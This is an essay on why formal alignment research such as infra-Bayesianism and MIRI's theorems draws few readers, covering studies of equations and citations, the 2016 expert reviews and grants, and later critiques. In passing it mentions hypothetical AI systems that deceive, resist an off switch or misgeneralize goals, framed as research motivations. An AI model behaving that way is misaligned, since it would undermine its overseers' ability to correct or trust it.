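By 2022 the theory had a communication problem, according to Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*. Demski, a prolific writer on agent foundations, wanted to hire someone to explain it better. He had talked to several people who had "bounced off" the existing posts and was tempted to conclude that nearly everyone did. The job required a full understanding of the mathematics, mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis, with reinforcement learning theory as a bonus. Few machine-learning researchers need all four of those areas of mathematics in their normal work.

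Demski had carefully worked through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still wasn't fluent enough to apply the concepts confidently in his own research. Follow-up work requires that fluency. He knew the field and considered the theory very promising, so neither a lack of interest nor doubt about its relevance can explain his difficulty. That makes his case stronger evidence than complaints from people who gave up on the first page.

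One commenter on his post had read four posts in the sequence before giving up, and only later realised that it was original research and not an exposition of textbook material. This commenter still didn't know what an inframeasure was "in words", and guessed that it might be a Bayesian model whose events were themselves Bayesian agents. Another commenter explained without symbols that an inframeasure is mostly a generalisation of a set of probability distributions, with a good rule for updating, but couldn't remember why one can't simply update every distribution in the set, and wrote "reasons i am forgetting". Kosoy replied that simple updating is dynamically inconsistent, as in the coin example.

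Kosoy's reply also mentioned that a 1993 decision-theory paper by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler already contained the correct update rule. The paper describes beliefs as preferences among actions and uses neither a-measures nor concave functionals, but Kosoy considers the result equivalent. According to Kosoy, the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is that it combines imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory. If the sequence had started from the 1993 paper, an economist who knew that paper might have found much of the opening familiar. Instead, the authors derived the rule in their own way and used new terms, so a reader who knew the older work had to recognise it under different names. Kosoy told Filan of having read little about imprecise probability when the idea came.

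Kosoy also wrote that it was unclear how general infradistributions needed to be. The simplest kind, the "crisp" infradistribution, is a closed convex set of ordinary probability distributions, where "convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member. The more general kinds mainly serve to make updating consistent, and Kosoy had come to think good learning algorithms mattered more in practice than a good update rule. In hindsight, readers could have learned a fair amount with crisp sets alone and put off the harder objects until they needed them for an application.

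The authors later added a note advising against the infra-Bayesianism sequence as an introduction, because it "uses obsolete notation" and was not written with teaching in mind. They now point newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. In a later comment on the introduction, Diffractor reported finding more connections and clearer ways of seeing the material over time. For example, the Nirvana trick had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that followed naturally once the mathematics was elegant enough. Such changes are normal for a new theory, but the authors posted their work after only five months, while they were still finding the best definitions, so the first people to learn the notation had to relearn parts of it.

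The posts that link to the introduction have widely varying karma scores:

| Post | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism" | February 2023 | 109 |
| "$500 Bounty/Contest: Explain Infra-Bayes In The Language Of Game Theory" | March 2023 | 87 |
| "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory" (announcement of a paper) | April 2025 | 81 |
| "A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism" | April 2023 | 70 |
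| "Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped" | January 2021 | 61 |
| "Basic Inframeasure Theory" | August 2020 | 41 |
| "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits" | May 2024 | 40 |
| "The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs" | April 2021 | 30 |
| "Belief Functions And Decision Theory" | August 2020 | 22 |
| "Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism" | February 2023 | 9 |

A critical review and a plea for an explanation both outscored every chapter of the theory in the table. "Basic Inframeasure Theory" and "Belief Functions And Decision Theory", the two chapters that follow the introduction, have 41 and 22 points. Comparisons between years are a bit unfair because the pool of voters changes, but "Performance guarantees" was posted in the same minute as the critical review, evidently as its technical companion, and the review has twelve times its score. The 2025 paper is an exception, with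 81 points, so a formal result can do well, though people can easily vote for an announcement without reading the paper.

### Equations and citations in biology

These readers describe a difficult theory that was presented unhelpfully, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble came from the equations themselves. Biologists have better data on that question. In *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, Fawcett and Higginson (2012) examined all 649 papers that three leading journals of ecology and evolution published in 1998. For each paper, they counted the equations per page, including only those set on their own lines, and the citations by other people up to May 2011. Their statistical model accounted for paper length, journal, and the tendency of well-cited papers to attract still more citations.

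Each additional equation per page in the main text was associated with 28% fewer citations. A paper with three extra equations per page would therefore be expected to get about 37% (0.72³) as many citations as a similar paper without them. The 95% confidence interval for the 28% figure runs from 8% to 43%, so the direction of the association is more certain than its size. Three extra equations per page would also be a lot for these journals, where the average paper had 0.43 per page and more than half had none.

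Most of the loss came from non-theoretical papers, whose citations fell by 35% for each additional equation per page. Citations from theoretical papers hardly changed, and theorists cited long papers more when they had many equations. Fawcett and Higginson sorted tens of thousands of citing papers by counting them as theoretical if the title or abstract used the word "model", excluding phrases such as "model organism". This rough method was right for 84.5% of a sample of 200 papers that they checked themselves.

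Equations in an appendix were associated with an estimated 1% drop in citations, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer citations to 52% more, so the study can't rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The link between equations and citations was also less clear for papers of ten pages or more, which include most formal alignment papers. Long papers without equations did best with non-theoretical readers, but among long papers that had equations, a higher density seemed to make no difference. The statistical test did not confirm that the link differs between long and short papers.

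### The objections

Several biologists and statisticians wrote to the journal to object, and James Gibbons's letter, *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater* (2012), most weakened the causal claim. Gibbons reran the analysis but let the effect of equations differ between journals. The new model fitted the data better. In *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory than *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, each additional equation per page was associated with about twice as many citations. Readers of a journal that specialises in theory apparently do not mind equations, and may even look for them.

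Gibbons also argued that papers with many equations are mostly theoretical, and biologists may be less interested in theory. That could be rational, because most proposed theories turn out to be wrong and a busy reader may prefer to wait for evidence. Fawcett and Higginson had no independent measure of how theoretical each paper was, so their citation counts can't distinguish dislike of equations from indifference to theory.

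In *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists* (2012), Andrew Fernandes pointed out that correlation is not causation and added that removing the equations could make communication worse. Spelling out "P < 0.05" in words takes several lines, and a paper written entirely that way might baffle even experts. Fernandes also doubted that citations measure understanding. BLAST, a tool for comparing genetic sequences, had about 32,000 citations at the time, yet biologists routinely misread the statistic it reports.

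Chitnis and Smith (2012) accepted the finding and blamed the readers. In *Mathematical illiteracy impedes progress in biology*, they warned that when equations move to an appendix, authors explain them less, reviewers are less likely to check them, and readers make less effort to understand them. As a cautionary example, they cited their own model of immunity to malaria, which they had described entirely through analogies. They later found that they could not turn it into mathematics, so nobody could build on it.

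Fawcett and Higginson say in the title of their reply that communicating theory requires "more explanation, not fewer equations". They had called added explanation the ideal solution from the start, in the University of Bristol's *Scientists struggle with mathematical details*, and recommended appendices mainly because the top journals are short of space. This answers the charge that they wanted to drive mathematics out of biology, but it doesn't answer Gibbons, because if readers are avoiding theory itself, more explanation won't bring many of them back.

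### Are physicists any different?

Physicists all learn a good deal of mathematics, so they make a useful comparison with biologists. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, counted equations and citations for papers in *Physical Review Letters*, a leading journal that covers all of physics. They found a pattern similar to the one in biology but thought the data too scattered to conclude that equations affected citations.

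An earlier study of 1,906 papers had not included a formal statistical test, so Fawcett and Higginson ran one on the same papers. The data suited the question because almost all the papers were four pages long and none had an appendix. In *Statistical Analysis of the Effect of Equations on Citations* (2016), they report 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page, with a confidence interval from 2% to 10%. Leaving out the most heavily cited papers raised the figure to 8%. At 6%, a paper with three extra equations per page would get 83% of the citations it would get without them, compared with 37% at the rate found in the biology study.

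Kollmer and colleagues (2016) answered that the data were still too noisy, and that a correlation would not prove causation. The first objection is weak, because researchers can detect a small average difference across nearly two thousand papers even though individual papers vary enormously. The second is stronger, because theoretical and experimental fields differ in size, which Kollmer told Physics World could produce the correlation by itself. It also undermines an estimate in Higginson and Fawcett's *Comment on 'Are physicists afraid of mathematics?'* (2016) that 45 moderately cited papers with many equations would have gained 476 citations in total if their authors had halved the density of equations. That estimate holds only if the equations kept readers away.

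The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, writing on the blog Backreaction (2016), accepted the correlation but disagreed that fear explained it. A paper with few words per equation is written for readers who already know the formalism, so fewer people can read it. For everyone else, working through the calculations often isn't worth the time if they will never use the subject. Hossenfelder also thought that specialists who know the equations may not want to read pages of added explanation. She preferred short technical papers that refer newcomers to a separate review.

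Equations seem to put physicists off less than biologists, as we would expect if they mainly deter people who haven't learned the relevant mathematics. But two studies with different journals and methods can't prove that training explains the difference. The disagreement continues in biology, where the 2025 essay *Poor hypotheses and research waste in biology* still treats poor communication between theorists and experimenters as a cause of wasted research.

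### When mathematics impresses people

Mathematics can also make research look better. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson, who had moved from pure mathematics to social science, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research abstracts from 0 to 100. One was about food sharing among Torres Strait islanders and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson had chosen one of the two at random and added a sentence with an equation that made no sense there, taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

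On average, people rated the abstract with the meaningless equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it. Those with degrees in the humanities or social sciences rated it 6.6 points higher, and a small mixed group, including people with degrees in education, rated it 13.9 points higher. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated it 1.3 points lower, a difference too small to mean much. Because Eriksson assigned the equation at random, this study, unlike the citation studies, shows a causal effect. But the participants were online workers paid 50 cents for about five minutes of work, and they judged a paragraph they didn't have to use for anything.

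People can therefore be impressed by mathematics they don't understand and still not engage with it. One commenter on Demski's post was "kinda confused" about infra-Bayesianism but had a sense that it was important. Another had kept it on a reading list for a while and decided to put it off again. Eriksson's result may apply less to alignment researchers, many of whom have the sort of degree that seemed to protect against the effect.

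### From biology papers to alignment posts

The finding that probably carries over best to formal alignment research is that equations deter readers from outside a paper's specialty, while specialists keep citing it. Here, those outside readers include most of the people who build and test AI systems. Unlike biologists who stopped at school mathematics, machine-learning engineers regularly use calculus, linear algebra and probability, so equations alone shouldn't deter them. But infra-Bayesianism requires functional analysis and convex analysis, which many of them never studied.

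The percentages don't apply to alignment research, because they describe printed journal articles, mostly from the 1990s and 2000s, and nobody seems to have made the same count for alignment papers or forum posts. An equation in an ecology paper also usually describes something readers already know, such as a population or a mating strategy, so they can often skip it and read the results. In the infra-Bayesianism sequence, the equations define the objects that all the later results are about. Someone who skips the definition of an sa-measure can't understand the next chapter, however much text surrounds its equations.

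The advice to put proofs in appendices doesn't help much either, because the infra-Bayesianism proofs were already in 15 separate posts and readers still gave up. The logical induction paper has its proofs in appendices too, but one of Demski's commenters noticed that readers can also get its main idea from the short version or from a talk. The commenter wanted something similar for infra-Bayesianism, a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that sacrificed some generality. The existing introduction explained the idea informally and the later chapters gave the full mathematics, but there was little in between.

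Infra-Bayesianism also allows a comparison that Gibbons found missing in biology, between different presentations of the same theory. Another of Demski's commenters said Kosoy's interview with Filan was the first thing on the subject they hadn't given up on. The non-technical explanation scored higher than any of the chapters in the table. Both cases suggest that the presentation drove away people who were interested in the ideas. But this evidence comes from a handful of readers and some votes, and a reader who enjoys an interview may never go on to the theorems. Fernandes recalled that Richard Feynman explained quantum electrodynamics to the public without mathematics, but thought that Feynman's readers could never do meaningful work in the subject. More readers of that kind would raise the comment counts but not the number of people who can extend a proof.

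Clearer writing can help readers reach the proofs sooner, but they still need a reason to start. One commenter on Demski's post had a background in mathematics and had once been excited about rigorous alignment research, so the prerequisites should have been less of an obstacle. This person also gave up, explaining that without already knowing what the theory was about, they couldn't tell whether it was worth the time to learn.

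## Why readers doubt that a theorem matters

Some people have doubted the value of the mathematics even after learning it. In 2016 a funder had twelve experts assess MIRI's theorems, and in 2023 a mathematician who had spent three months on infra-Bayesianism published a long and mostly critical review of it. Many of their objections were about how the theorems could be useful, so easier notation would not have resolved them.

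### From a theorem to a safer system

A theorem about an ideal agent makes a real system safer only if it meets three conditions. Its assumptions have to hold, at least roughly, for that system. The result has to apply to the system as people train and run it, with limited data and computing power. And somebody has to be able to act on the result, for example by changing the design or refusing to deploy the system. If each condition independently had an even chance of being met, the theorem would have a one in eight chance of helping.

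Experts who reviewed three MIRI papers in 2016 found problems throughout. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, quotes and answers the reviews, and he agrees with a surprising amount of what the reviewers wrote.

A paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar is relevant to an AI that has to decide whether to replace itself with an improved version. If the AI acts only on what it can prove, it needs a proof that the new version reasons soundly. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the AI can't in general prove that a successor that reasons as it does is sound. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented a limited way around this in HOL, a program for checking proofs.

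One reviewer doubted the assumption behind the problem, expecting real agents to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helps. Soares replied that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that doesn't work, it probably won't work well either. But he mostly agreed with another reviewer, who thought practical systems were unlikely to run into this obstacle. He explained that MIRI used logic because logicians already had good tools for describing what programs do. The real subject was reasoning with limited time to think, as in logical induction.

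A second paper, "Inductive Coherence", gives a way to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that eventually respects the logical relations between them. A reviewer objected to "eventually" and wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably now. A system that misses some pattern can be safe if it is suitably unsure of itself, while a system with MIRI's guarantee could be certain of something it hasn't proved, so long as more computation would correct it. The reviewer preferred work like double Q-learning. Q-learning, a popular way to train agents by reward, tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Double Q-learning corrects this, and researchers got better performance by applying it to modern neural networks. Soares did not object to such research but expected machine-learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

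The outside reviewer of the HOL paper pointed out that it included no case study and seemed to lack a working proof checker inside HOL, which a self-modifying program would need. Soares reported that a follow-up project led by Kumar was "slow going" because HOL itself needed work. He added that MIRI hoped to nudge the people who verify software towards tools that could handle self-modifying programs, and never meant to build AI out of theorem provers. That aim is reasonable, but it means another group of people has to take an interest before the theorem makes anything safer.

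A proof can also have gaps. In the third paper, on learning from delayed feedback, a reviewer found problems in a lemma that the main theorem depends on, but suspected the authors could repair it with considerable effort. Soares admitted the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications.

### Five results and a grant

Open Philanthropy had commissioned the reviews to help it decide on a grant. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five: the three papers above, an unfinished draft by Kosoy on "optimal predictors", and logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured results from newer staff, since the funder wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

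Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the four written papers, with two advisers on each. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were the outside reviewers, but the HOL paper got only one of them because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people with the right background. Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers then spent a day discussing the reviews. They could also draw on Dewey's roughly 100 hours of study.

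The advisers concluded that the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The HOL paper was a notable exception, as its reviewer thought it technically impressive and believed that relatively few computer scientists could have done it. Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews. The five results together seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. This comparison was harsh, and perhaps slightly unfair given the tilt towards newer staff, but the advisers had at least seen the details.

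The advisers' judgement on relevance was more damaging. They generally didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of advanced AI, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Ten years later, companies still build their most capable systems with deep learning, so that condition now looks considerably more likely to hold.

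Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000. Its stated reasons for the grant include MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, the researchers MIRI had drawn into the field, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review, so the grant was not a payment for the theorems. Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its verdict. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

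### A poor reception, predicted in advance

Before the reviews came in, Soares wrote down probabilities for the outside reviewers' verdicts. The table shows these probabilities and what reviewers thought of each paper.

| Paper | "Bad" | "Meh" | "Good" | Actual reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | 60% | 20% | One reviewer "unexcited", another "not extremely impressed" |
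| Learning from delayed feedback | 35% | 57% | 8% | Gaps in a proof; "very little" added to existing knowledge |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Reflection in HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

He predicted the general mood correctly, but he gave the paper that did best only a 10% chance of a good verdict. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

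Open Philanthropy notes that MIRI expected a cool reception whether or not it had made substantial progress, because reviewers wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the reviews were not evidence of whether it had made such progress. But a funder that accepts this argument has little to judge the work by except the researchers' own opinion of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, had sent a different warning in advance, which Soares reproduces. Yudkowsky expected techniques that would work in a safe AI to have very simple cores, which a reviewer could read in three paragraphs and think, "Oh I could have thought of that." When MIRI's proofs looked hard, he said, MIRI was "flailing around" in a subject it didn't yet understand. His example of progress was Stuart Armstrong's proposal for making an AI indifferent to whether anyone uses its off switch. The proposal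 failed completely, but people who knew of it could at least see that the problem was open. On this view, reviewers shouldn't judge a theorem by its difficulty. That is a good answer to the criticism that the results were unimpressive, but it does much less to answer the advisers who doubted the relevance of the whole agenda.

Soares's best example of what the reviewers missed comes from two papers they had judged separately. "Inductive Coherence" shows how to respect logical relations between claims, and the paper on delayed feedback shows how to learn statistical patterns in claims, such as patterns in the digits of π. Soares agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling alone. Surprisingly, the simplest methods for the two tasks conflicted, and attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction.

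Soares traced most of the remaining disagreement to two other questions that checking the proofs doesn't help answer: how hard it is to make a smarter-than-human system safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI people build first. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about the first and more optimistic about the second.

### A larger grant and a 10% chance

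In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence for the grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who had an outstanding reputation in the field and was interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made other grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

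So one enthusiastic and well-qualified reader made a great difference. On balance, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the value of MIRI's research after hearing its advisers' arguments, but the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become more robust. A funder can act on a small chance of a very large benefit, but a researcher with dozens of other papers to read this month may reasonably decide not to spend time on it.

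Dewey quantified his own doubts the same year. He found MIRI's case, as he summarised it, fairly compelling: people may be unable to intervene once an advanced AI is running, designers without a satisfying account of how it should reason will make many mistakes, and even small mistakes could be catastrophic. He agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and some design mistakes would be disastrous. But he couldn't find any case where researchers had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a fault in it. The obvious candidate was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer could simulate and favours the simple ones. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit.

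Dewey gave about a 20% chance that MIRI's kind of research, if it matured and little other alignment research took place, would significantly help people build safe AI. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research. He thought it more promising to train systems directly on human examples of reasoning and human judgements of it, an approach fairly close to how companies later trained language models. He still wanted someone to fund some of the formal work, because a 10% chance of helping was enough to justify it and few others would pay for it.

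Soares answered with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of the language C chose to mark the end of a text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. The decision looked small, but it was still causing security holes more than four decades later. Dewey then asked which failures a particular piece of MIRI's mathematics would prevent. Soares said the two usually didn't pair up simply, and that a better understanding of counterfactual reasoning, for example, would help a little with deception, unstable goals and much else. This may well be true of basic research, but it gives a doubtful reader no single failure to check the theorem against.

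### Cannonballs that circle the Earth

Yudkowsky's fullest reply to such doubts is "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a dialogue MIRI published in 2018. It is set in a world with aeroplanes but no Newtonian mechanics. Beth works at an institute for rocket mathematics and worries that nobody knows how to get a rocket to the Moon. Alfonso thinks the pilot could point the nose at the Moon and steer.

Beth's colleagues are working out how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth knows this, but says he is drawing "much too straight a line" from the mathematics to future rockets. She argues that anyone who could really plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so being unable to solve it is a sign of deep confusion. She uses cannons because people have studied their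 trajectories for centuries, much as Soares used logic because the tools already existed. A precise model also lets one person show another that a design fails, whereas someone with a vague plan can always reply, "my rocket won't do that".

The dialogue explains well why a theorem need not describe any real machine. If the aim is to become less confused, asking for the steps from assumptions to training to action is the wrong test, at least at first. But the example gives Beth an unfair advantage, because readers know that orbital mechanics took people to the Moon, and so Alfonso looks foolish from his first line. Nobody knows whether a theory of logical uncertainty will be as useful for alignment as calculus was for rocketry, or of no use at all, and Beth herself admits that it's hard to tell in advance which questions will matter. Even the right theory may leave most of the work undone.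 *An extended rocket alignment analogy*, a later reply, accepts that Newtonian mechanics would help a great deal but points out that reaching the Moon required solving many other problems.

A theory that removes confusion may also arrive too late. Yudkowsky himself came to think that AI was advancing too quickly for agent foundations to have much effect.

### Has it already been useful?

David Manheim called that conclusion premature in 2023 and claimed that foundational research had already helped. He wrote that many experimental safety projects were investigating issues that foundational researchers had identified years earlier.

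Commenters asked for examples, and Manheim gave two. The first was that much work on reading the internal activity of neural networks responds to earlier worries about deceptive AI. The second was work on goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. That work has roots in Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. One commenter objected that the early work on both topics was conceptual and contained almost no mathematics. Manheim replied that this was too narrow a use of "mathematical", because the same researchers had done both conceptual and mathematical work under the same heading.

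The commenter made the stronger argument, at least where formal research means definitions, theorems and proofs. People can warn about deception in plain prose. Manheim also mentioned quantilizers, a mathematical proposal for systems that optimise less hard, but he described them as inspired by Goodhart's law. In that example a prose idea led to mathematics, and he needed to show the reverse.

His other arguments don't depend on past success. Advanced AI might take longer than people expect, and methods that work on systems near human level might fail on far more capable ones. Mathematicians who could work on the theory also aren't always as well suited to machine learning. A mathematician in the discussion imagined the alignment problem arriving in waves. Current methods might handle the first few, but intuition would eventually fail, as it did when physicists studied very small scales,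 and abstract theory would be one of the few guides left. This is a decent reason to keep some theorists at work, but it supports many possible theories, so it gives a reader no particular reason to learn infra-Bayesianism.

### Experiments and soldering irons

People often ask researchers in agent foundations what experiments they plan to run. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) says this feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. He studies a real phenomenon, agents, but almost entirely with mathematics, and he thinks this is why many people don't "get" the field. He can't experiment on very powerful agents because they don't exist and would be dangerous if they did. Existing models, in his view, don't show the behaviour he wants to explain. He believes the information is already available but researchers don't understand it. He compares his work to the theory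 of computation, which Alan Turing developed before anyone had built a modern computer.

In the longest reply, a commenter accused him of a selection effect, because people remember the elegant mathematics that later turned out to be useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. The commenter added that computation may be unusual in having such a clean theory, since people have failed to formalise plenty of other intuitive concepts. The main objection was that humans and current AI models are both somewhat agent-like and can be studied now. If a theory of agents explains nothing about either, the commenter saw little reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI. Another commenter compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter is out of reach of experiment.

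A defender of Altair pointed out that most experiments are forgotten too, which weakens the selection argument. The question about humans and current models is much harder to answer. Altair replied that he wants testable predictions about current and near-future systems but doesn't yet have a theory strong enough to make them. He had been working on it for a little over three years and thought it might take a few more. While forming conjectures, he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. His answer is candid, but it also gives other researchers a good reason to wait.

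One commenter on *Agent foundations* had expected language models to predict data from the universal distribution reasonably well without extra training, and they apparently did. The universal distribution is a theoretical ideal of prediction that gives more weight to sequences that short programs can produce. Sceptics ask for successful predictions like this one, though the commenter called the connection to theory "very loose".

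### A mathematician's three months

David Matolcsi, who had a background in pure mathematics, chose infra-Bayesianism because it looked like the closest match. Matolcsi wrote the critique near the end of a fellowship with Kosoy as mentor. Matolcsi didn't claim to understand the theory in full detail, and reported Kosoy's estimate that only three people did.

Matolcsi was most surprised by how few results there were. The posts begin with important problems and continue with long stretches of formulas, so Matolcsi had assumed that the formulas solved a large part of the problems. They turned out to be mostly definitions, groundwork and conjectures. Matolcsi could very rarely point to a desirable property that had been proved for infra-Bayesian agents but was false or unproven for AIXI. The theory handled puzzles like Newcomb's problem well and seemed to improve on older accounts of an agent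 in a world too complex for it to model. It did not yet address traps, which are mistakes an agent can't recover from and therefore can't safely learn about by trial. Matolcsi thought this was respectable output for two people working for a few years on very hard problems, but a weak reason for a newcomer to work on this theory instead of attempting their own.

Matolcsi also doubted that the first dangerous AI would resemble any ideal agent. Napoleon loosely approximated an ideal reasoner, since he had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he learned something new. But a theory of ideal reasoning would hardly have helped British generals predict his movements or his schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful. Kosoy expected a better theory to give useful insight into real systems as approximations of the ideal, and hoped that people could eventually build AI on principles they understood.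 Matolcsi expected companies to build AI that nobody understands before that happened.

The most serious objection concerned infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of the theory in which an agent cares about which computations the universe runs. Under the mathematics, the agent can't give any computation a value below zero, so it can't count suffering as worse than nothing. It would agree to torment people for ages in exchange for an ice cream. Kosoy knew about the problem and suggested that in a finite universe, a region of torment would take up space that the agent could fill with something better. Kosoy said this argument might easily be wrong, and thought that working out the mathematics was usually a better way to gain understanding than "lots of philosophical hand-waving".

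This objection came from engaging with the theory, and it gave other people something specific to work on. Matolcsi wrote a separate post about it. In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published "Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism", which addresses the restriction. Ogren's post has 43 points and no comments on the forum's *Infra-Bayesianism* page.

Another reader of the review argued that the theory solves Newcomb's problem only because the answer is put in by hand, through the infinite reward the agent gets if the predictor guesses wrong. Kosoy replied that a newer version doesn't need this device, and that the real advantage is in learning. When an agent repeatedly plays an arbitrary game of this kind, ordinary reinforcement learning can fail to reach the best reward, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it. The proof assumes, roughly, that nothing depends on what the agent would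 do after seeing something that never happens. This partly answers Matolcsi's complaint about missing results, though Kosoy added that it describes a standard for algorithms to meet, not an algorithm.

### What clearer writing could change

The reader who raised the point about Newcomb's problem thanked Kosoy and, having understood the explanation, decided not to study the theory in depth because their basic philosophical approaches were too far apart.

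Dewey had looked for signs that poor communication explained the lack of interest in MIRI's work on ideal agents. He thought communication and social dynamics had limited support for MIRI's decision theory among philosophers. The few he knew who had seriously evaluated it persuaded him that it was a significant advance, yet it had won fewer supporters in philosophy than he would have expected. But he didn't think this was enough to explain the reaction of AI researchers. The 2016 reviewers had described the papers' questions and intended uses thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately. Researchers elsewhere had also taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as how to specify what people value and how to build systems that accept correction, despite MIRI's unusual style and its position outside academia.

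His evidence is good but not conclusive, because he knew the four advisers far better than he knew the outside reviewers. Christiano's relative optimism also suggests that readers can come to think better of the subject as they spend more time on it. But Christiano had worked with MIRI before, and people who already like a subject tend to stay with it longer.

Better exposition could still remove quite a few doubts. MIRI could have presented its two papers on logical uncertainty as halves of one problem. Soares accepted that "Inductive Coherence" lacked natural examples and that the notation in its companion was needlessly strange. Stating at the start of the HOL paper that nobody planned to build an AI out of theorem provers would have prevented another misunderstanding. A plain list of what had and hadn't been proved in infra-Bayesianism would have quickly corrected Matolcsi's expectations,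 though it might also have led some mathematicians to leave before they learned enough to contribute.

Rewriting a paper cannot settle whether future AI will resemble an ideal agent, how soon it will arrive, or whether training on human judgement will be enough to make it safe. Results could shift opinion on the first question, particularly if a theorem correctly predicted something unexpected about a trained model.

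## What readers, reviewers and authors gain from engaging

A researcher who thinks a theorem might matter still has to decide whether to spend the time finding out. In a simple model, studying the theorem is worthwhile if p × B is greater than c, where p is the chance that it matters to the reader, B is the benefit if it does, measured in hours of the reader's own work, and c is the number of hours it takes to understand.

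Few people may end up reading a highly formal post closely. Suppose a forum has 2,000 readers and 2% of them, or 40 people, have the prerequisites. If 5% of those 40 spend 20 hours on the post, it gets two serious readers. These numbers are invented, but Kosoy's estimate that three people fully understood infra-Bayesianism is in the same range.

### Waiting for someone else's verdict

Suppose one of the 40 qualified readers thinks the post has a 10% chance of mattering, in which case it would be worth 100 hours. Studying it takes 20 hours and the expected benefit is 10, so the reader skips it. If someone else publishes a reliable verdict that takes an hour to read, the reader can start with that and study the post only if the verdict is good. The expected gain is then 0.1 × (100 − 20) − 1 = 7 hours.

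Waiting for a verdict is better even when the post is worth reading without one. If the post has a 30% chance of mattering, a reader who studies it straight away gains 10 hours on average, while one who waits for the verdict gains 23.

At the 10% chance, the first reader to review the post loses 10 hours studying it and perhaps another 10 writing the review, while the other 39 readers gain 273 hours between them. The group would be far better off with a review, but each member would prefer that someone else wrote it. A verdict can be very valuable, as the one on logical induction was for MIRI's second grant, but mostly to people other than the reviewer.

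If everyone waits, the comment section stays empty, and the next reader learns little from the silence. Suppose a serious reader comments 30% of the time on a good result and 20% of the time on a poor one. With two serious readers, a good result gets no comments 49% of the time and a poor one 64% of the time. Someone who initially gave the result a 50% chance of being good should lower that only to 43%. If all 40 qualified readers had studied the post, silence would be extremely unlikely either way, but it would lower the chance to below 1%. People who are used to popular posts may therefore treat silence under a difficult one as much stronger evidence against it than it is.

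The model leaves out curiosity, and it doesn't show that readers who skip a theorem are making a mistake. If the chance that the theorem matters really is tiny, the 38 people who skipped it were right to do so. The model also predicts that a mathematician looking for a research topic will read far more than an engineer, because the reading could lead to years of research. David Matolcsi was in roughly that position when he spent three months on infra-Bayesianism.

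### Votes favour what most people can judge

Voting takes seconds, but readers first need an opinion of the post. The staff of the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, have explained that most voters vote up, so a post's score, called karma, depends heavily on how many people feel able to judge it. All ten of the site's top posts of 2022 were about the movement itself, although such posts received less than a third of the year's karma. The staff gave the imagined example of an author whose post about a problem with randomised trials gets some appreciation, but whose quick post about the site's font gets a lot of karma because everyone has a view on fonts. Karma also affects how long a post stays on the front page, so an early lead brings more readers and more votes.

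The same arithmetic puts a theorem at a disadvantage. If 20 visitors can judge it and all of them give it two points, it scores 40. An essay that 600 visitors can judge also scores 40 if one in thirty gives it two points.

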